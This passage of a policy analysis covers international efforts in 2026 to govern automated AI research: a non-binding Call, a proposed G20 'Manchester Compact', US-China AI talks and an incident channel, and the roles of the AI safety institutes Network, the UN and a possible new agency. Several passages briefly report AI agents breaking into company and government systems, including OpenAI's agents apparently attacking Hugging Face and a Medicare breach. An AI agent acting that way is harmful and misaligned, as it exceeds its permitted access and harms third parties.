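The 20 countries on the list published on 21 September were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The statement remains open, so other leaders may have joined since. The Jakarta Post noted that the US, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

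The Call is not binding. It asks for testing before "deployment", which would not cover automated research if companies took that word to mean public release. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the Call as a first step but wanted more. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) repeats a demand from Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, that countries press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately and keep the limits until research has made it safe.

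Andy Burnham's proposal of 30 November has more to do with automated research. The UK will chair the G20 in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree on a Manchester Compact with four guardrails, which 10 Downing Street sets out:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
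- AI serves science, medicine and the public good, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham justified the plan by warning about AI systems that could build themselves without human control, but the guardrails are more general. A company could report incidents well and still hand all of its research over to AI. The compact's effect on automated research will therefore depend on the details, which UK AISI is meant to provide in draft standards before the next G20 summit.

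That summit takes place on 14 and 15 December at Trump National Doral, the Trump family's resort near Miami, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). Leaders there will also consider formally adopting the Carolina Principles. Britain has already supported them at ministerial level, so it will have to present its standards as filling a gap in existing law.

The timetable for the compact is slow. The Manchester summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. That is about four months before OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every five months, it will grow about fivefold between Burnham's announcement and the summit. The Straits Times reports that Burnham told Parliament the world couldn't wait that long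 to act.

### Washington and Beijing

The US and China announced a dialogue on AI after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September. Beijing had confirmed in May that the two countries would hold formal talks on governing AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

The two governments published very similar summaries. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), they will exchange views on risks and benefits, hold another exchange by November, and establish a channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) lists the same items. The Americans wrote "super intelligence" throughout and the Chinese wrote "artificial intelligence", but the difference in wording doesn't change anything in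 the agreement.

Trump and Xi disagreed more about the purpose of the talks. Before the meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the fullest account of the plan on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The national institutes are experienced in testing, but the exchange would also have to cover tests during internal use to be relevant to automated research.

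The incident channel could be more useful, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements don't explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. A government also can't send a warning before it has the information. OpenAI took nine days to establish that its own agents were probably behind July's attack on Hugging Face. If the victim had been Chinese, Washington would have had nothing useful to tell Beijing for most of that time.

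Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This commitment is about weapons and would not stop a company from automating all of its research. China promised more cooperation on AI in its summary of the meeting, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails", but this goes further than other coverage and is weak evidence that they did.

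It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the new dialogue or whether the leaders' meeting counted as the exchange promised for November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the Miami summit.

### The argument between them

At Chapel Hill, Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued for light rules. Business Standard quotes him as saying that governments should "regulate practical and actual harm" and leave hypothetical harm alone. A better version of his argument is that nobody knows how far automated research will go, so a rule written now may restrict the wrong thing, and fifty countries that copied it would all have to correct it. The rule might also delay a medicine. Everyone notices an accident, but the people whom the medicine would have saved are hard to identify, so they have little influence on the rule.

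The case for common controls is that one country's AI can harm another. Suppose a safeguard would cost the developer's home country 10 and prevent harm worth 15 on average, 6 at home and 9 abroad. If the home country counted only its own losses, it would leave the safeguard out, because it would be paying 10 to avoid 6. All the countries together would gain 5 by requiring it. The Medicare breach followed this pattern, since OpenAI ran the agent and an Australian agency had to deal with the results.

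But by the same arithmetic, a common rule requiring the safeguard would make the world worse off if the safeguard prevented only 8 of harm. So governments disagree partly about facts, such as how often research agents cause harm and how much a given safeguard reduces it, and better measurement could narrow that disagreement. They also disagree about who should decide. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the Shenzhen summit. He would presumably still object to foreign control even if the measurements supported a common rule.

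AI agents have broken into real companies and government systems. That meets Huang's standard of practical and actual harm, so his standard now supports more regulation than he might like. Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, cited those attacks at Chapel Hill as a reason for governments to coordinate, though the Commission had just endorsed the Carolina Principles. Waiting for harm before regulating is sensible when the first harm is small and repairable, but it is much riskier for automated research, where a fault could pass into several generations of models before anyone noticed.

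### How the institutes can work anyway

Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU signed the Call, but the Network's other five members didn't. All ten can still work together on measurement, because deciding how to count automated research doesn't commit anyone to restricting it.

Before the Network's first meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) recommended that the institutes work on questions that evidence can answer, such as how well a safety measure reduces a particular risk. It recommended leaving each government to decide how much risk is acceptable, since that is mostly a question of values.

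Suppose the Network agreed on a method and found that AI led 40% of a company's research, measured by working time. Australia could demand an independent evaluation, the EU could ask for documents, and the US could do nothing. The three governments would disagree about policy while accepting the same 40% figure. The American institute could defend taking part by citing a US-sponsored G20 statement in favour of measurement science.

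This only works up to a point, because choosing what to measure is political. Once governments can measure how automated AI research is, somebody will propose a limit on it. A US administration that expects this might block the measurement to avoid that debate. Members who wanted the measurement could then go ahead without the US, as they did in the last two joint tests, but they would have much more trouble getting data from American companies.

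Money could also become a problem. The Associated Press puts the US institute's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's. That budget wouldn't allow even a willing US institute to do half the work of a large joint project. The institute could, however, contribute something more valuable by persuading the companies to open their records.

### What to do about China

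China has no single state body like UK AISI. Its closest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a loose coalition of research institutions that includes Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Singer, Elmgren and Guest describe its origins in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025). The coalition can represent Chinese researchers at a meeting, but foreign institutes can't assume it speaks for the government or can make a company open its records.

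The Network has never included China, although China signed the Bletchley declaration. Adan and colleagues thought the US and its allies might be reluctant to work with the Chinese government, so they suggested admitting specific Chinese researchers, university centres or technical organisations as associates or observers. Observers would join specific projects and see selected material, but would not vote. They also suggested that methods for national security tests be shared only among countries that already exchange intelligence.

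Observer status would require little of the Network's members, and Chinese experts could help to spot flaws in a shared test. But it would be of limited help with automated research. The British and American institutes have already tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, without help from Beijing, because its developer published the weights. They lack information about how Chinese companies use their models internally, and a university centre probably couldn't provide it. The American institute, which sees the Network partly as a way to counter authoritarian influence, would also be hard to persuade.

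A separate channel between Washington and Beijing avoids the question of membership and puts the two governments with the most influence over frontier developers in direct contact, which is a big advantage in an emergency. But every other country depends on them to pass on what they learn. If an agent from a Chinese company broke into a server in Nairobi, the published terms would not require either the US or China to warn Kenya.

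A UN body would include both China and Kenya from the start. Without one, countries may gradually split into two groups. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators claim China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. If these countries adopted Chinese methods for testing models while the Network's members used their own, the results could be very hard to compare. The pilot test showed that even close allies can get different scores from the same model.

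These options are compatible, and the incident channel should come first, since both governments have already agreed to it. Chinese institutions can also use the Network's methods without an invitation, because the Network publishes them. A Chinese laboratory could repeat one of the joint tests on a model that anyone can download and publish its score. If the score matched the Network's, both sides would have some evidence that they can measure the same thing, which they would need before agreeing on any limit.

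### Where should joint work happen?

In July, Sam Altman proposed a US-led forum of governments and independent experts in a Financial Times article, summarised in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The forum would set standards, assess capabilities and risks, and give access to the technology to countries and companies that followed the rules. Altman named aviation safety rules, financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as models. The idea had come up at the G7 summit in France, where leaders of seven rich democracies met executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

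| Home | Speed | Expertise | Legitimacy | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Moderate, and faster in small groups | High | Limited to its ten members | The US but not China |
| The G20 | One leaders' summit a year | Little of its own | Broad, but leaves out most countries | The US, China and the EU |
| The UN | Slow | Growing, through its scientific panel | Highest | Nearly every country |
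| A new agency | Years to set up | Depends on funding and staff | High if many countries join | Only countries that accept its rules |
| A US-led forum | Potentially fast | High, with help from companies | Weak outside America's allies | American companies, probably not China |

The most attractive part of Altman's plan is the offer of access. Countries would have a reason to keep to the standards if breaking them meant losing the best models. The IAEA offers a similar bargain, giving countries that accept inspections help with peaceful nuclear technology. But the offer would also give Washington a great deal of power over the other members. Washington cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models in June, so allies have reason to worry about depending on a forum it leads. SiliconANGLE reports that Brookings Institution analysts wanted the G7 to accept the industry's help only if the resulting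 agreement was enforceable.

A new agency could have stronger powers, but it would take years to set up. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA began work in 1957. On the same schedule, an agency that leaders first called for in September 2026 would open in the spring of 2030. It would also have few tools for inspection until verification methods improve.

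The UN has also moved slowly. It held its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, following a commitment members made in 2024, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Its independent scientific panel could be more useful to the institutes in the short term. The panel warned on 21 September that existing safeguards were "unravelling", and UN Secretary-General António Guterres invited AI safety institutes to contribute to its work, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Countries without their own institute could learn about the Network's results through the panel.

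The G20 has kept the US and China talking for longer than any newer forum. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) reviews 71 official documents from 2016 to 2024 and reports no language of race or rivalry in their discussion of AI governance. This is encouraging, but diplomats choose wording that everyone can accept, and companies in those countries competed fiercely throughout the period. The G20's 2019 AI principles were non-binding, like the Carolina Principles.

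The Network is the best available place for technical work on automated research. It already has people who can design a test, read an agent's records and find out why two teams disagree. It can start without a treaty, but it can't give its own standards political force. Adan and colleagues suggested a partnership in which the Network would supply expertise and speed, and larger forums would supply legitimacy. Britain is unusually well placed to arrange this because it coordinates the Network and will chair the G20 in 2027. It could bring the leaders in Manchester a definition that several institutes have already tested, instead of asking twenty governments to write one.

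The G20 works by consensus, so the US or China could block the compact or reduce it to a statement of good intentions. Willing countries could then sign their own version, as the signatories of the Call did. But without the US and China, such a compact would have little influence over most of the companies that are automating their research.
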